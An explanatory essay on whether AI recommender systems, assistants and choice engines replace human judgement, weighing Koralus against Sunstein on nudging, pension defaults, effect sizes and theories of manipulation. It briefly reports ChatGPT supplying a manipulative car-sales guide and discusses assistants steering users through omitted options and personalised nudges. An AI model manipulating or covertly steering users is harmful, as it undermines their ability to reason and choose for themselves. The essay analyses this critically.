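# AI that curates information and nudges beliefs: does it replace human judgement?

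## What it would mean for AI to replace human judgement

Artificial intelligence shapes what people believe mainly through two kinds of product. Recommender systems rank posts, films, news stories or goods for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft arguments and give advice in conversation. Assistants are much newer and have spread quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. The number of people is probably smaller because, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI's method may count someone twice if they have two accounts or clear their browser cookies.

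People disagree about whether all this help leaves them doing their own thinking. The strongest warning concerns central control, where one operator sets the criteria a system uses to select, rank or advise for all its users. The Oxford philosopher Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, fears that such an operator could steer whole populations through small adjustments to what each person sees, without forbidding anything or telling a lie. Even well-meant steering would follow the operator's idea of a good outcome, and it would have no natural limit if people came to consult an AI system on nearly every decision, from lunch to pensions to politics. Koralus calls the result "autocomplete for life", in which the priorities that determine how a person's life turns out come less and less from that person.

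Koralus also describes an opposing ideal, in which people still use AI to help them decide. Modern life demands more and more decisions, and someone who refuses all help may make them badly. AI could instead act like a good philosophy tutor, who raises questions the student had not considered and leaves the student to reach a view, quite possibly one the tutor rejects. Such consultation is deliberate, because the person decides when to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answer. The most ambitious claim is that people who consult AI in this way end up with judgements that are no less their own than before, and more robust because they have been tested against questions those people would not have thought of alone.

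### The basic terms

*Curation* means selecting and ordering the information a person sees. A bookseller does it when filling the front table, and so does a news app that picks ten stories for the morning. *Choice architecture* is the way a person's options are presented, including what happens if the person does nothing. Examples include the order of dishes on a menu and an office printer's default of single-sided printing. A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. An office manager who changes the printer's default to double-sided nudges the staff, because anyone can switch it back but most people will leave the setting alone.

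*Manipulation* is influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person, for example by tricking them or bypassing their reasoning. A car dealer who invents a rival buyer to hurry a customer manipulates that customer, even if the car is a bargain. Philosophers disagree about exactly what makes manipulation wrong.

*Epistemic autonomy* is forming, checking and revising one's beliefs using one's own judgement. Someone exercises it when they hear that a favourite restaurant has got worse, eat there again and decide that it hasn't. *Deference* is adopting another's conclusion because they reached it, not for reasons one has weighed oneself. Most people sensibly defer to a pharmacist who tells them that two medicines shouldn't be taken together, though theories differ on when deference is reasonable and what its drawbacks are.

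AI replaces a person's judgement when their conclusion comes from the system's criteria and no longer depends on their own reasons.

Two recent writers discuss this worry under the name "cognitive sovereignty", but they mean different things by it. Konigsberg, in *Cognitive Sovereignty*, defines it as an individual's capacity to remain the author of the process that leads to their beliefs. This involves noticing when a tool is producing one's conclusions, staying in touch with how one's judgements form, and distinguishing conclusions one has reasoned to from those one has absorbed and then approved. Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, applies the term to groups and nations as well as individuals, and means their ability to keep their identity and think autonomously when assistants hold deep personal memories of their users. Brcic's recommendations include a right to move those memories between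 providers, and domestic data centres. A country that ran its own AI models on its own soil would have gone a long way towards national sovereignty in Brcic's sense, even if its citizens let those models form all their opinions and so lost their sovereignty in Konigsberg's sense.

Both writers present the concept as new, but many competing terms are in use, including "cognitive liberty", "mental integrity" and "neurorights". The preferred term in *Why we turn to AI systems*, a policy paper from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is "cognitive integrity". Konigsberg wants another term because older accounts of intellectual autonomy dealt with visible pressures, such as propaganda or the wish to conform. An AI assistant's answer comes in reply to a person's own prompt, often in something like their own voice, and they may not experience it as pressure.

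### Four degrees of involvement

AI can supply information for a decision, shape the options, supply the conclusion, or act. Suppose Marta is voting on whether her town should borrow money to rebuild its public swimming pool and repay the loan through a property tax. She cares that children in the town have nowhere to learn to swim, and that her father, who lives on a small pension, would have to pay the tax on his house.

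Suppose first that Marta only wants information. She asks an assistant what the measure would cost the owner of a house like her father's, and it answers ninety dollars a year. The assistant has already selected what to tell her, since any short answer leaves things out, but she still has to decide whether a pool is worth ninety dollars a year of her father's money.

Software shapes Marta's options when it affects which considerations and alternatives she meets, and in what order. Because she lingers on posts about drowning accidents, her social media feed might rank them above posts about tax bills. An assistant might compare rebuilding the pool with closing it and leave out that the council could patch the old one for a tenth of the price. Every statement she reads may be true, and she reasons as carefully as before, but somebody else has selected what she reasons about. This kind of influence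 is already common. *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*, from the Cosmos Institute, which runs grants and fellowships for people who build AI, estimates that algorithms mediate very roughly a fifth of people's waking hours. The estimate is based on five hours a day on social media, video and music platforms, and assumes that recommendation engines steer about two-thirds of that time.

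If Marta asks an AI assistant how to vote on a ballot measure, it may tell her to vote yes and give three neatly stated reasons. Whether it has replaced her judgement depends more on what she does with the advice than on the advice itself. She may check it against her father's tax bill, notice that it doesn't account for him, and vote no. Or she may vote yes because the advice sounded right.

Finally, the system may act as an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks on a person's behalf. It could request Marta's postal ballot and prepare it, leaving her only to sign it. Delegating a vote this way is hypothetical, but people can already delegate other tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities".

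Unlike these degrees, a similar scale from the Cosmos Institute ends in replacement. On that scale, technology first augments people, then configures their choices, then simulates their judgement, and finally replaces them when it executes decisions on their behalf. Konigsberg draws the line earlier, between a tool that gives a person information, prompts or alternatives to work through and one that constructs the reasoning or produces the conclusion.

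Konigsberg's line looks like the better guide. Marta still uses her own judgement if she decides to vote no and tells the agent to prepare the ballot. She may use none if she copies down "yes" without thinking, even though no agent has acted for her. The Cosmos Institute concedes something close to this about autopilots, which shift the pilot's judgement from handling the aircraft to supervising it. But Konigsberg's line is only approximate, because shaping the options can displace judgement as much as supplying the answer does. A feed that hid every mention of the tax from Marta would keep her from taking her concern for her father into account.

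### Why influence alone is not replacement

Outside influence on a belief does not by itself make the belief somebody else's. Marta's view of the pool was shaped partly by the teacher who taught her to read a budget, the local newspaper's endorsement and a friend who swims every morning, but nobody would say that they voted in her place. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called the idea that autonomy requires freedom from all external influence "a philosophical fantasy". Cavalli treats autonomy as a matter of degree, between complete determination and self-determination, and thinks it varies with a person's surroundings as well as with the person.

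The teacher and the friend are easy cases, since they give Marta something to reason with and she can answer back. The newspaper is harder. Its editor sets the criteria for every reader and prints opinions that nobody requested, which sounds a lot like central control. Still, Marta knows which page carries the endorsement, she can buy a different paper, and she can argue about it with neighbours who read the same words. (Personalised influence weakens that last check, as Koralus points out, because the neighbours may have seen something else.)

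A related objection is that an assistant's reasoning may be the user's own reasoning, done elsewhere. It draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if it plays the role that memory plays. Konigsberg replies that a notebook gives back what its owner put in, whereas a language model produces arguments its user never formed and might never have reached. That seems right in the usual case, but the reply is weaker when someone goes through the model's argument step by step and makes it their own. Konigsberg adds that even if thinking with AI is real thinking, it remains to be seen whether the person can still think without it.

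Sources of influence also differ in how much they know about the person they influence. CFG accepts outside influence as part of human development, but not influence that exploits superior knowledge of a person's weak points to get past their deliberation. A newspaper editor knows next to nothing about Marta. An assistant with a year of her conversations in memory might hold a detailed record of her worries about her father, and Brcic argues that this kind of memory gives an AI system deep psychological leverage. An operator could use that record to exploit her worries or to make the assistant's advice far more useful to her.

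### Four questions to ask of any system

Whether AI replaces a person's judgement depends partly on who sets the criteria. If Marta tells an assistant to put the cost to pensioners first, she has set the standard for its answer. If the assistant orders the arguments by what keeps users reading, the company has set the standard, and the same is true when the company's aim is civic-minded. Central control matters here because a single choice of criteria affects every user at once.

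It also matters whether *the person asked* for the advice. The Cosmos Institute calls it a "saving grace" of language models that people usually request their recommendations, while recommender systems push theirs. Requested advice at least begins with a decision by the user, but it can go beyond the request. Marta might ask what the pool costs and get an opinion on how to vote. And if Konigsberg is right that an answer to one's own prompt doesn't feel like pressure, people may be less on guard against advice they asked for.

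Another question is *whether the person can see and contest the influence*. CFG's test is that people should in principle be able to become aware of an influence, evaluate it against their own goals and contest it. Marta can see that the assistant said yes, but she can't easily see that it left out the option to patch the old pool. To contest an influence, people need a way to do it, such as asking for the opposite case, turning off the ranking or going to another source. They also need to suspect that there is something to contest, and knowing about AI may not make them more suspicious. Konigsberg cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which people working with AI assistance overestimated how well they had done, and those who understood the technology better overestimated by more.

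The test closest to the definition of replacement is whether a person's conclusion would change if their own reasons changed. Suppose Marta has voted yes on the pool and then learns that the tax on her father's house will be five times what she thought. She might still support the pool because she cares about it that much. But some change in what she knows or values should be able to change her mind. If none could, because "yes" was only ever the assistant's answer, then her own reasons played no part in her conclusion.

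It is harder to judge whether an assistant has replaced someone's judgement when the assistant is well informed. It might keep a record of Marta's reasons and revise its advice whenever they changed. Her vote would then follow her reasons, even though she had not weighed them herself. By the definition above, this is not replacement, but by Konigsberg's standard she has still lost something, because she no longer has any connection with the process that produced her view.

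Marta's explanation of her vote can't settle whether AI replaced her judgement either. Cavalli describes a Lund University experiment in which researchers asked people to pick the face they found most attractive, then handed them a photo of a different one. Most people didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Researchers can get better evidence by changing the advice or the reasons and seeing what people then conclude.

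## Pension defaults and AI advisers: the dispute over nudging

The standard example of a nudge is automatic enrolment in a workplace retirement plan. In the United States this is usually a 401(k), an account into which employees pay part of their salary, often with a matching contribution from the employer. If Marta starts a new job under the older arrangement, she saves nothing until she fills in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, her employer signs her up at a set contribution rate, puts the money into a set fund, and tells her that she can change either or drop out. Her options are the same in both cases, and only the result of doing nothing differs.

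Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees who joined a large American company before and after it switched to automatic enrolment. Participation among new hires more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. Many of the new savers also kept the company's default contribution rate and fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Keeping it often cost them money, because they missed part of the employer's matching contribution and passed up funds with better long-term prospects.

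Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. If inertia keeps Marta from opening the envelope, she has reached no conclusion about saving, so the default replaces no judgement of hers. If she opens it, assumes the company picked the rate for a reason and keeps it, she is deferring to advice that the company may never have meant to give. She didn't ask for the default in either case, but she can see it in writing and undo it with a form, and she would have a reason to do so if her father's tax bill left her short of cash.

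### Thaler and Sunstein's case

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, made the general case for such policies in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They argued that employers and governments should arrange choices to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Many employees think they should save more but never get round to it, and a default can get them to save more without forcing them. Thaler and Sunstein call their position libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because it steers people towards an outcome somebody thinks is better for them, and libertarian because they can refuse. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, places this position between those of coercive paternalists, who favour mandates and bans, and antipaternalists.

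Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, compares a good nudge to a GPS, which shows drivers how to reach their own destination but leaves them free to ignore the route. He denies that the basic point of nudging is to exploit people's biases, since a reminder helps forgetful people without exploiting their forgetfulness. The GPS comparison suits reminders better than pension defaults, because drivers choose the destination themselves, whereas Marta's employer guesses what she wants.

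The public seems to care about something like this difference. Sunstein discusses a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans by Hagman and colleagues, in which majorities in both countries backed most of the nudges, including a cafeteria layout that favoured healthy food. But only 42.9% of Americans favoured making people organ donors unless they opted out, and only 45.7% favoured an opt-out carbon fee on air fares. Sunstein suspects that people object when a designer uses their inertia against them, at least if the choice is morally sensitive or costs them money. A pension default also relies on inertia, although the money it takes from Marta's pay remains hers.

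Sunstein's most general defence is that nobody can avoid choice architecture. A shop has to put something near the door, and a form has to treat a blank in some way. Whoever designs them will influence what people choose, whether or not they mean to. He concludes that it is pointless to object to nudging as such, and that critics should object to particular nudges instead. He does so himself in Verfassungsblog's *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), where he criticises a hypothetical rule that would count voters as supporting the incumbent unless they indicated otherwise. He also wants nudges to be transparent and open to public scrutiny, and he warns against manipulation.

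The argument works for the pension form because the company has to do something about employees who return nothing. It could refuse to proceed until they answer, but Sunstein replies that requiring people to choose when they would rather not can itself be paternalistic. The argument leaves open who should do the designing, for how many people, and over how much of their lives.

### AI choice engines

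A default treats everyone alike, but people differ, so an intervention that improves choices on average can still leave many people worse off. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, begins with evidence that these differences matter. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people who most need help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Some households value reports on their energy use, while others would pay not to receive any.

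Sunstein's remedy is the *choice engine*, a tool that takes information about a person's situation and preferences and recommends an option. For a pension, an engine might take account of Marta's age and her father's dependence on her, rule out the plans that plainly don't suit her, and enrol her in the most promising of the rest. For a car, it might label three models Good, Better and Best and explain the ranking. The engine could factor in years of fuel costs, which buyers may neglect because of *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to costs and benefits that come soon. It could also include the harm the car's emissions do to other people, either by default or only if the buyer asked.

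Engines could differ in how hard they push. One might simply list suitable options. Another might ask Marta whether she was sure, and require several clicks, before she could pick a fund with high fees. The most paternalistic kind would forbid her to pick it. (That kind no longer nudges, since it removes an option.)

Sunstein's proposal includes safeguards because a choice engine might rely on a few crude cues such as age and income, have biases of its own, or be built by designers who just want people's money. When he asked ChatGPT in 2024 for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it gave him ten techniques, including showing customers much more expensive cars first, along with some remarks about ethics. He wants lawmakers to update consumer protection for AI and to scrutinise choice engines for deception and manipulation. They might also restrict hidden fees and "dominated"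 options, which are worse than an available alternative in some respects and better in none. He insists on a high degree of freedom of choice because people care about different things. In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein again defends the proposal as a way to make life "more free", while accepting that illiberal AI is already in place.

### Koralus's reply

Koralus's warning about central control, that even well-meant steering by AI threatens people's autonomy, rests on six main premises:

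1. Choice settings that grew up without a plan differ from settings that somebody designed to steer people.
2. People correct errors through decentralised learning, in which many of them try things, see what happens and adjust. Nudges based on one central model of the world get in the way of this.
3. Personalised nudges remove the shared experience that a community needs in order to scrutinise them.
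4. AI can extend nudging from a few decisions to every kind of decision.
5. Reliance on AI advice reinforces itself, because people partly discover what they value by making decisions.
6. Central criteria invite outsiders to exploit them.

Koralus answers the inevitability argument by distinguishing planned from unplanned settings. Sunstein uses "choice architecture" so broadly that it covers a sunny day or a romantic moon. Koralus objects that one might as well call the uncharted Amazon garden architecture. Every city has a layout, but that doesn't make urban planning inevitable, since nobody planned the layouts of many old cities. Koralus adds that a liberal government has to distinguish between what it does and what it fails to prevent. This seems right, and it stops Sunstein from justifying a nudge on the ground that people would have been influenced anyway. But it doesn't show that there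 is anything wrong with the nudge, and Koralus accepts that defaults are sometimes appropriate.

The argument relies more heavily on its premise about learning. Koralus's models are markets and science, where no central body sets prices or decides what is true, and mistakes come to light because many people respond to them. He also cites the economist John List's finding that the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they already own, shrinks as they gain experience of trading. So practice may remove some of the biases that nudges only compensate for.

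His pension example is ingenious. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could count on a pension based on their final salary, so it made sense to accept whatever the employer had arranged. Reforms then shifted the planning to employees, and the old habit became a bad one. A new default may help them for now, but it leaves them just as unpractised at planning when conditions next change. Default plans could even contribute to such a change, because they favour index funds, which track a whole market instead of picking shares, and some economists worry that a widespread shift into these funds could make the financial system less stable.

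Koralus offers these as possibilities, not predictions. In lectures at Yale in 2012, Sunstein had already listed the danger that official action may reduce learning. He replied that such objections rest on empirical assumptions that may not hold in a given case. Trial and error also works best when results come quickly and mistakes do little harm, as with choosing lunch. Marta would probably learn little from having to join a pension by herself, since she might not discover a mistake until she was sixty-five.

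Sunstein presents personalisation as the great advantage of choice engines, while Koralus objects to it. People can argue about a warning label only if they have all seen it, and a choice engine may show each person something different. A general notice that an AI system "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be of little use. This is awkward for Sunstein, who makes transparency a condition of acceptable nudging. But the rules can be public even when the outputs differ, just as people with different tax bills can still argue about the tax code. A regulator could make operators publish an engine's criteria and could test the engine with invented customers, although neither would be easy if the engine had learned its criteria from data.

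Central criteria also attract people who want to game them. Agencies that used to sell help with search rankings now help clients appear in ChatGPT's answers, a service that becomes more valuable as more people rely on the same criteria. Koralus admits that separate AI systems may share this weakness if developers train them on the same data.

An AI adviser differs from a pension default mainly in scope. Marta meets the default once in each job, but she might consult an assistant many times a day. Koralus thinks that advice on that scale could shape the standards by which she judges advice, including her view of whether to keep asking for it. In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord builds on this idea to reply to *Liberal AI*. (The institute also funded Koralus's paper, so the two are not independent.) McCord points out that John Stuart Mill valued choosing partly because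 it exercises people's judgement, which weakens without use. The better an AI adviser performs, the more reasonable it becomes to defer to it, and the less practice people get. After ten years they could still opt out, but they would be poorly placed to judge whether they should.

McCord's evidence for this is suggestive. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, school students who had ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems but then 17% worse in an exam without it. Becker and colleagues found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. But these studies measure learning and speed, not whether people increasingly defer to AI. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version that gave students hints instead of answers, which largely removed the harm, so the effect depends on how the system helps as well as how much people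 use it.

Koralus's conclusion depends on the premises about learning, scope and reliance. Suppose AI advisers guided most decisions, and people therefore stopped learning from their own choices and became less able to notice what had happened. They would lose autonomy even if the operator were transparent and nobody had gamed its criteria. Exploitation and the loss of scrutiny make central control worse, but good regulation might deal with both. The distinction between planned and unplanned settings serves only to rebut the inevitability argument.

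### Are nudges strong enough to worry about?

People who fear AI nudging often assume that it would be powerful. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, gave this assumption its best-known form in 2017, when she coined "hypernudge" for nudging that runs on large-scale data analysis. Unlike a pension default, which stays as the employer set it, a hypernudge keeps changing, because the system tracks how each person responds, adjusts what they see next, and draws on the behaviour of all its other users. Yeung had in mind systems such as search rankings and social media feeds. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, describe how algorithms increasingly replace human designers in arranging people's choices.

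Ordinary nudges may be rather weak, however. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, that puts the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of people who weren't nudged, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect. But researchers are more likely to publish trials in which a nudge worked. Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for this *publication bias* and estimated an average effect of 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero. That lowers the 67% to about 52%. They also found that effects varied a good deal, so some nudges may work well even if the average one barely does.

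Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the problem of selective publication by obtaining complete records from two "nudge units", teams that run trials for government agencies. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average in trials from academic journals was 8.7 points, and DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication. The units mainly tested letters, emails and other messages, so these figures are a poor guide to the strength of defaults.

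Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, found that automatic enrolment adds much less to savings than early results suggested. They studied nine companies that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both, and compared about 62,000 employees who joined in the year after the change with about 56,000 who joined in the year before. When they used the early studies' approach, saving rose by an average of 2.6% of income. When they used longer records and allowed for job changes and withdrawals, the increase fell to 0.6%.

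Part of the shortfall comes from how American pensions work. Employees who leave early can forfeit some of the employer's contributions, and people cash out 42% of their balances when they change jobs. The shortfall also comes from employees' own decisions about how much to save. Those without automatic enrolment raised their contributions on their own and closed much of the gap with those who were enrolled automatically. Choukhmane, cited by Choi and colleagues, estimated that among employees who stayed in their jobs, automatic enrolment added nothing further to total contributions after the first year. Where automatic increases were the default, only 43% of employees at 21 companies accepted the first increase, and 29% accepted the third. Acceptance may be higher elsewhere, since plans run by the investment firm Vanguard show about 60%, and Choi and colleagues warn that their own sample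 of firms is small.

These figures bear on whether a pension default replaces judgement, because many employees have overruled their employer's choice within a few years. This suggests that their savings don't depend on the employer's criteria alone. But opting out doesn't prove that they thought hard about it, since some may just have wanted the cash.

This evidence creates a difficulty for Koralus. He cites the finding by Maier and colleagues to support his point that framing effects are less common than popular books suggest and that psychologists have to work hard to find them. But if rewording a choice seldom changes it, an AI system that reworded every choice would not have much power over anyone.

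Hypernudging may be more powerful than ordinary nudging because it is personalised, but on this evidence that is only a reasonable hypothesis. An average effect near zero could conceal nudges that work strongly on a few people and hardly at all on the rest, and an AI system could learn which to use on whom. However, the evidence that Sunstein gives for personalising, such as the energy reports, mostly shows that some people are better left alone, not that people are easier to move when a nudge suits them. Koralus points to Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to target political messages, but the scandal is better evidence that the firm tried this than that it worked. Neither cites an experiment that compares a personalised AI nudge with a generic one, and the 2025 studies in McCord's essay concern people's skills.

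A better answer is scope, because a small effect could add up if it touched enough of a person's life. Suppose a nudge changes 1.4 decisions in every hundred, as in the government trials, and Marta consults an assistant about twenty decisions a day. Over a year, nudges would change about a hundred of her decisions. If they came from many different sources, they might roughly cancel out, but a single operator's nudges could all push the same way. This estimate is crude, because people may learn to ignore constant nudges, and the pension studies show how far an early effect can shrink.

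The fear also looks stronger when it extends beyond nudges, which leave every option in place, to assistants that leave options out. Marta's assistant, for example, failed to tell her that the council could patch the old pool. Estimates of how well nudges work have little bearing on how much such omissions matter. Koralus's worry about learning is largely about omissions, since he fears that people will have fewer chances to think about the alternatives that an AI system's model has ruled out.

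### A choice engine that the user controls

Sunstein's best answer to Koralus is that nobody has to run choice engines centrally. He suggests that people might choose their own engine, from a "Keep It Simple" version to a "Tell Me Everything" version, and tell it what they care about, including whether to count harm to others. An engine that Marta picked and set to her own goals would be much closer to a GPS than to a pension default, because she would have set the criteria and asked for the advice, and the recommendation would change if her goals did. If many firms offered engines built in different ways, one firm's mistake would no longer mislead everybody.

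Koralus doubts that people would want nudges from a system that worked for them. He asks who would buy an agent that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked, and infers that many nudges make sense only if somebody else controls the AI. This underrates how often people deliberately constrain themselves. They put the alarm clock across the bedroom, install software that blocks social media, and hand their cigarettes to a friend. Someone trying to quit might well pay for the gruesome warning. Koralus also proposes a personal AI system that its user owns and can choose in a competitive market, though he wants it to raise questions instead of steering the user. He and Sunstein could therefore agree more about who should control the AI than their dispute suggests.

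Many people may not take control. If employees tend to keep the contribution rate they start with, people may also keep the settings that come with their assistant. Sunstein suggests that AI could assign people to a simple or a detailed engine, according to what it predicts they would choose if they were well informed and free from bias. But the supplier would then be setting the criteria for everyone who never changed the assignment. Sunstein also considers engines that the law might require, and the government could set some of the criteria for those.

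McCord points out that somebody also has to decide what counts as a bias. Suppose Marta tells her engine that she wants to retire at sixty-five but keeps spending her spare money on her father. The engine could classify this as present bias and steer her back towards her savings target, or it could infer that she cares more about her father than about her retirement date. Her spending is consistent with both. The engine could leave the decision to her by asking which is right. If it silently assumed present bias, it would be applying a standard she had never accepted, and she might mistake the result for help with her own goals.

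Koralus's argument about the danger of reliance doesn't depend on central control, so user control doesn't remove that danger either. Marta could own her engine, choose its goals with care, and still lose the habit of weighing her retirement against her father's needs. She could still change the goals, but she would have less practice noticing when they needed to change, unless she sometimes worked through the decision herself before looking at the recommendation.

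## A delivery app's prompt: when influence becomes manipulation

Sunstein accepts nudges only if they don't manipulate people, so to defend nudging he needs a way to tell manipulation from ordinary influence. Philosophers have proposed several, and they disagree even about simple cases. Koralus describes one such case. A customer in a hurry opens a food delivery app in a big city with practically endless choice. Left alone, they would order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would probably choose the same after thinking it over. But the app shows a large banner asking whether they have seen what is most popular in the area today. They feel a pang of worry about missing out and let it decide their order.

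Suppose the customer is Marta and the popular dish is a burger. The banner is true and doesn't remove any options or change any prices, so it is a nudge. The designer has a respectable reason for using it, since he or she can't vouch for every restaurant on the app, and a popular one has at least attracted a lot of people. Koralus still thinks the banner threatens Marta's autonomy, because fear of missing out isn't a criterion she would stand by on reflection. Whether it also manipulates her depends on what manipulation is.

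### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions, meaning that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a cognitive bias or a low mood, and manipulation is more worrying when it targets one person's particular weakness. But the definition requires only that the influence is hidden and that someone intends it to be.

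Susser and colleagues' judgement of a similar prompt suggests that Marta's banner isn't manipulative. Uber has messaged drivers who try to log off to tell them, for example, that they are $10 short of making $330. These messages exploit people's preoccupation with goals, but the researchers don't call them manipulative, because they are neither hidden nor closely targeted. Marta likewise knows that a delivery app wants to sell her food.

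They are more suspicious of a message in which Minnesota told its citizens that 90% of them pay their taxes. The message was true, but they call it "plausibly manipulative" because its purpose may have been hidden. Whether the banner is manipulative therefore depends on what Marta can safely assume about it. She would be wrong about why she was seeing the burger if "most popular" meant the dishes that earned the app the highest commission, or if the app showed the banner only to customers whose past orders marked them as easily swayed. In either case, Susser and colleagues would have good grounds to call the banner manipulation.

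The main objection is that people can manipulate others openly. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. The buyers may know what the agent is doing and still be swayed. Susser and colleagues reply to such cases that a person who knows about an influence and can't resist it has been coerced, while a person who could resist it but doesn't has simply acted on bad reasons. This reply saves the definition, but hardly anyone would describe a successful guilt trip as either coercion or persuasion. Still, Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, acknowledges the definition's appeal. It is hard to say what is wrong with an influence that the victim knows about and goes along with willingly, and if the victim goes along unwillingly, it starts to look like coercion.

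### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses on the state of mind that a manipulator tries to produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), he argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make a person's beliefs, desires and emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The banner gives Marta no false belief, but it may well give her a misplaced worry and make her think too much about popularity.

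This account deals well with trickery but less well with nagging and peer pressure, which needn't put anything false or inappropriate into a person's head. Noggle therefore widened it in 2025, proposing that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Pressure does this by getting people to act *akratically*, meaning against their own better judgement. Marta makes this kind of mistake if she orders the burger while still thinking that the fish would be the better dinner.

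Writers who hold this kind of view disagree about whose standard determines what counts as faulty. In his 1996 version, Noggle used the influencer's. By that standard, a designer who uses the banner to make people anxious is manipulating them, but not one who honestly thinks popularity is a good guide to dinner. Others use an objective standard, so whether the banner manipulates Marta depends on whether her worry is misplaced. It probably is, if she wanted a light meal and already knew where to get one.

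Susser and colleagues object that manipulation can also improve a decision. In their example, someone who loves martinis but worries about gaining weight plans an evening of drinking. Friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing the drinker will probably see them, and the drinker decides to abstain. The articles caused no obvious fault in the drinker's thinking, but the drinker might well feel manipulated after learning why the friends posted them.

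### Does the banner engage Marta's reasoning?

In his 2016 book *The Ethics of Influence*, Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This makes manipulation a matter of degree. A small label reading "popular today" gives Marta a fact to weigh, while a full-screen sign that she sees when she is hungry and short of time is more likely to get a quick reaction. But dinner doesn't call for much deliberation, so Sunstein could reasonably say that even the large sign engages that capacity enough.

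Susser and colleagues point out that the word "sufficiently" brings in a value judgement. Sunstein allows that manipulation might be justified to save a kidnapping victim. But if tricking the kidnapper was right, it is hard to see in what sense the trick engaged the kidnapper's reasoning too little.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised a broader worry about nudges in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). They argue that liberty requires both having options and controlling how we evaluate them. Giving someone information or arguments respects that control, but using flaws in their decision-making to steer them does not, even if every option stays open and the person benefits.

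Neil Levy replies in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019) that critics and defenders of nudging both wrongly assume that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to psychological mechanisms that exist to respond to such reasons. The employees in Madrian and Shea's study who took a pension default as investment advice were treating it as a reason, and often it was a decent one. Klenk similarly points out that people often believe a credible source without consciously working through what it told them, and nobody thinks the source has manipulated them.

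Levy's reply works well for a visitor who knows none of the local restaurants, since popularity is some evidence of quality. It works less well for Marta, who already knows a good restaurant. The banner adds little to her evidence, yet it determines what she eats. One rough test is whether her response varies with the strength of the evidence. If the banner said the burger was popular in a city three hundred miles away, she should care much less. If she felt the same pang, she would be reacting to the word "popular" rather than to a reason, and Hausman and Welch's objection would apply.

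### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect on a person and the aim of revealing reasons to that person doesn't explain the choice of method. The influence need not be hidden or ill-intentioned. Whether the banner is manipulative therefore depends on why the app shows it. The banner led Marta astray, but it isn't manipulative if the company thought that popularity would help customers choose well. If the company uses it because it sells food, and would just as readily have used a countdown clock, the banner is manipulative, even if some customers get a better dinner as a result.

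Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, accepts a surprising consequence of this, that a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects such arguments to win is manipulating them. To detect indifference, he suggests comparing the method somebody chose with the one they would have chosen if their aim were to reveal reasons. An app designed to give Marta reasons might have told her that the burger would take fifty minutes to arrive and that she had disliked a similar one in March. Koralus similarly describes rhetoric as the art of changing people's views while indifferent to whether this helps them find the truth, and he thinks recommender systems have automated much of it.

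This may cover too much. Most shop windows exist to sell things, and few shopkeepers ask whether a display reveals reasons, so many ordinary displays could count as manipulative. Klenk admits that he still has to avoid classifying too many AI systems as manipulative, and that the idea of revealing reasons needs more work.

### Four changes to the banner

Suppose the app adds a line explaining that it shows the banner because customers in a hurry tend to order what they see there. Susser and colleagues would now have no reason to call the banner manipulative. For Klenk the line changes nothing, since the company still uses the banner for the same reason. He also objects to treating disclosure as the cure, because that leaves the victims to protect themselves when regulators should be restraining the manipulator. On Noggle's and Sunstein's accounts, it matters whether the line affects Marta.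 If she is too rushed to compare restaurants, she probably won't read it.

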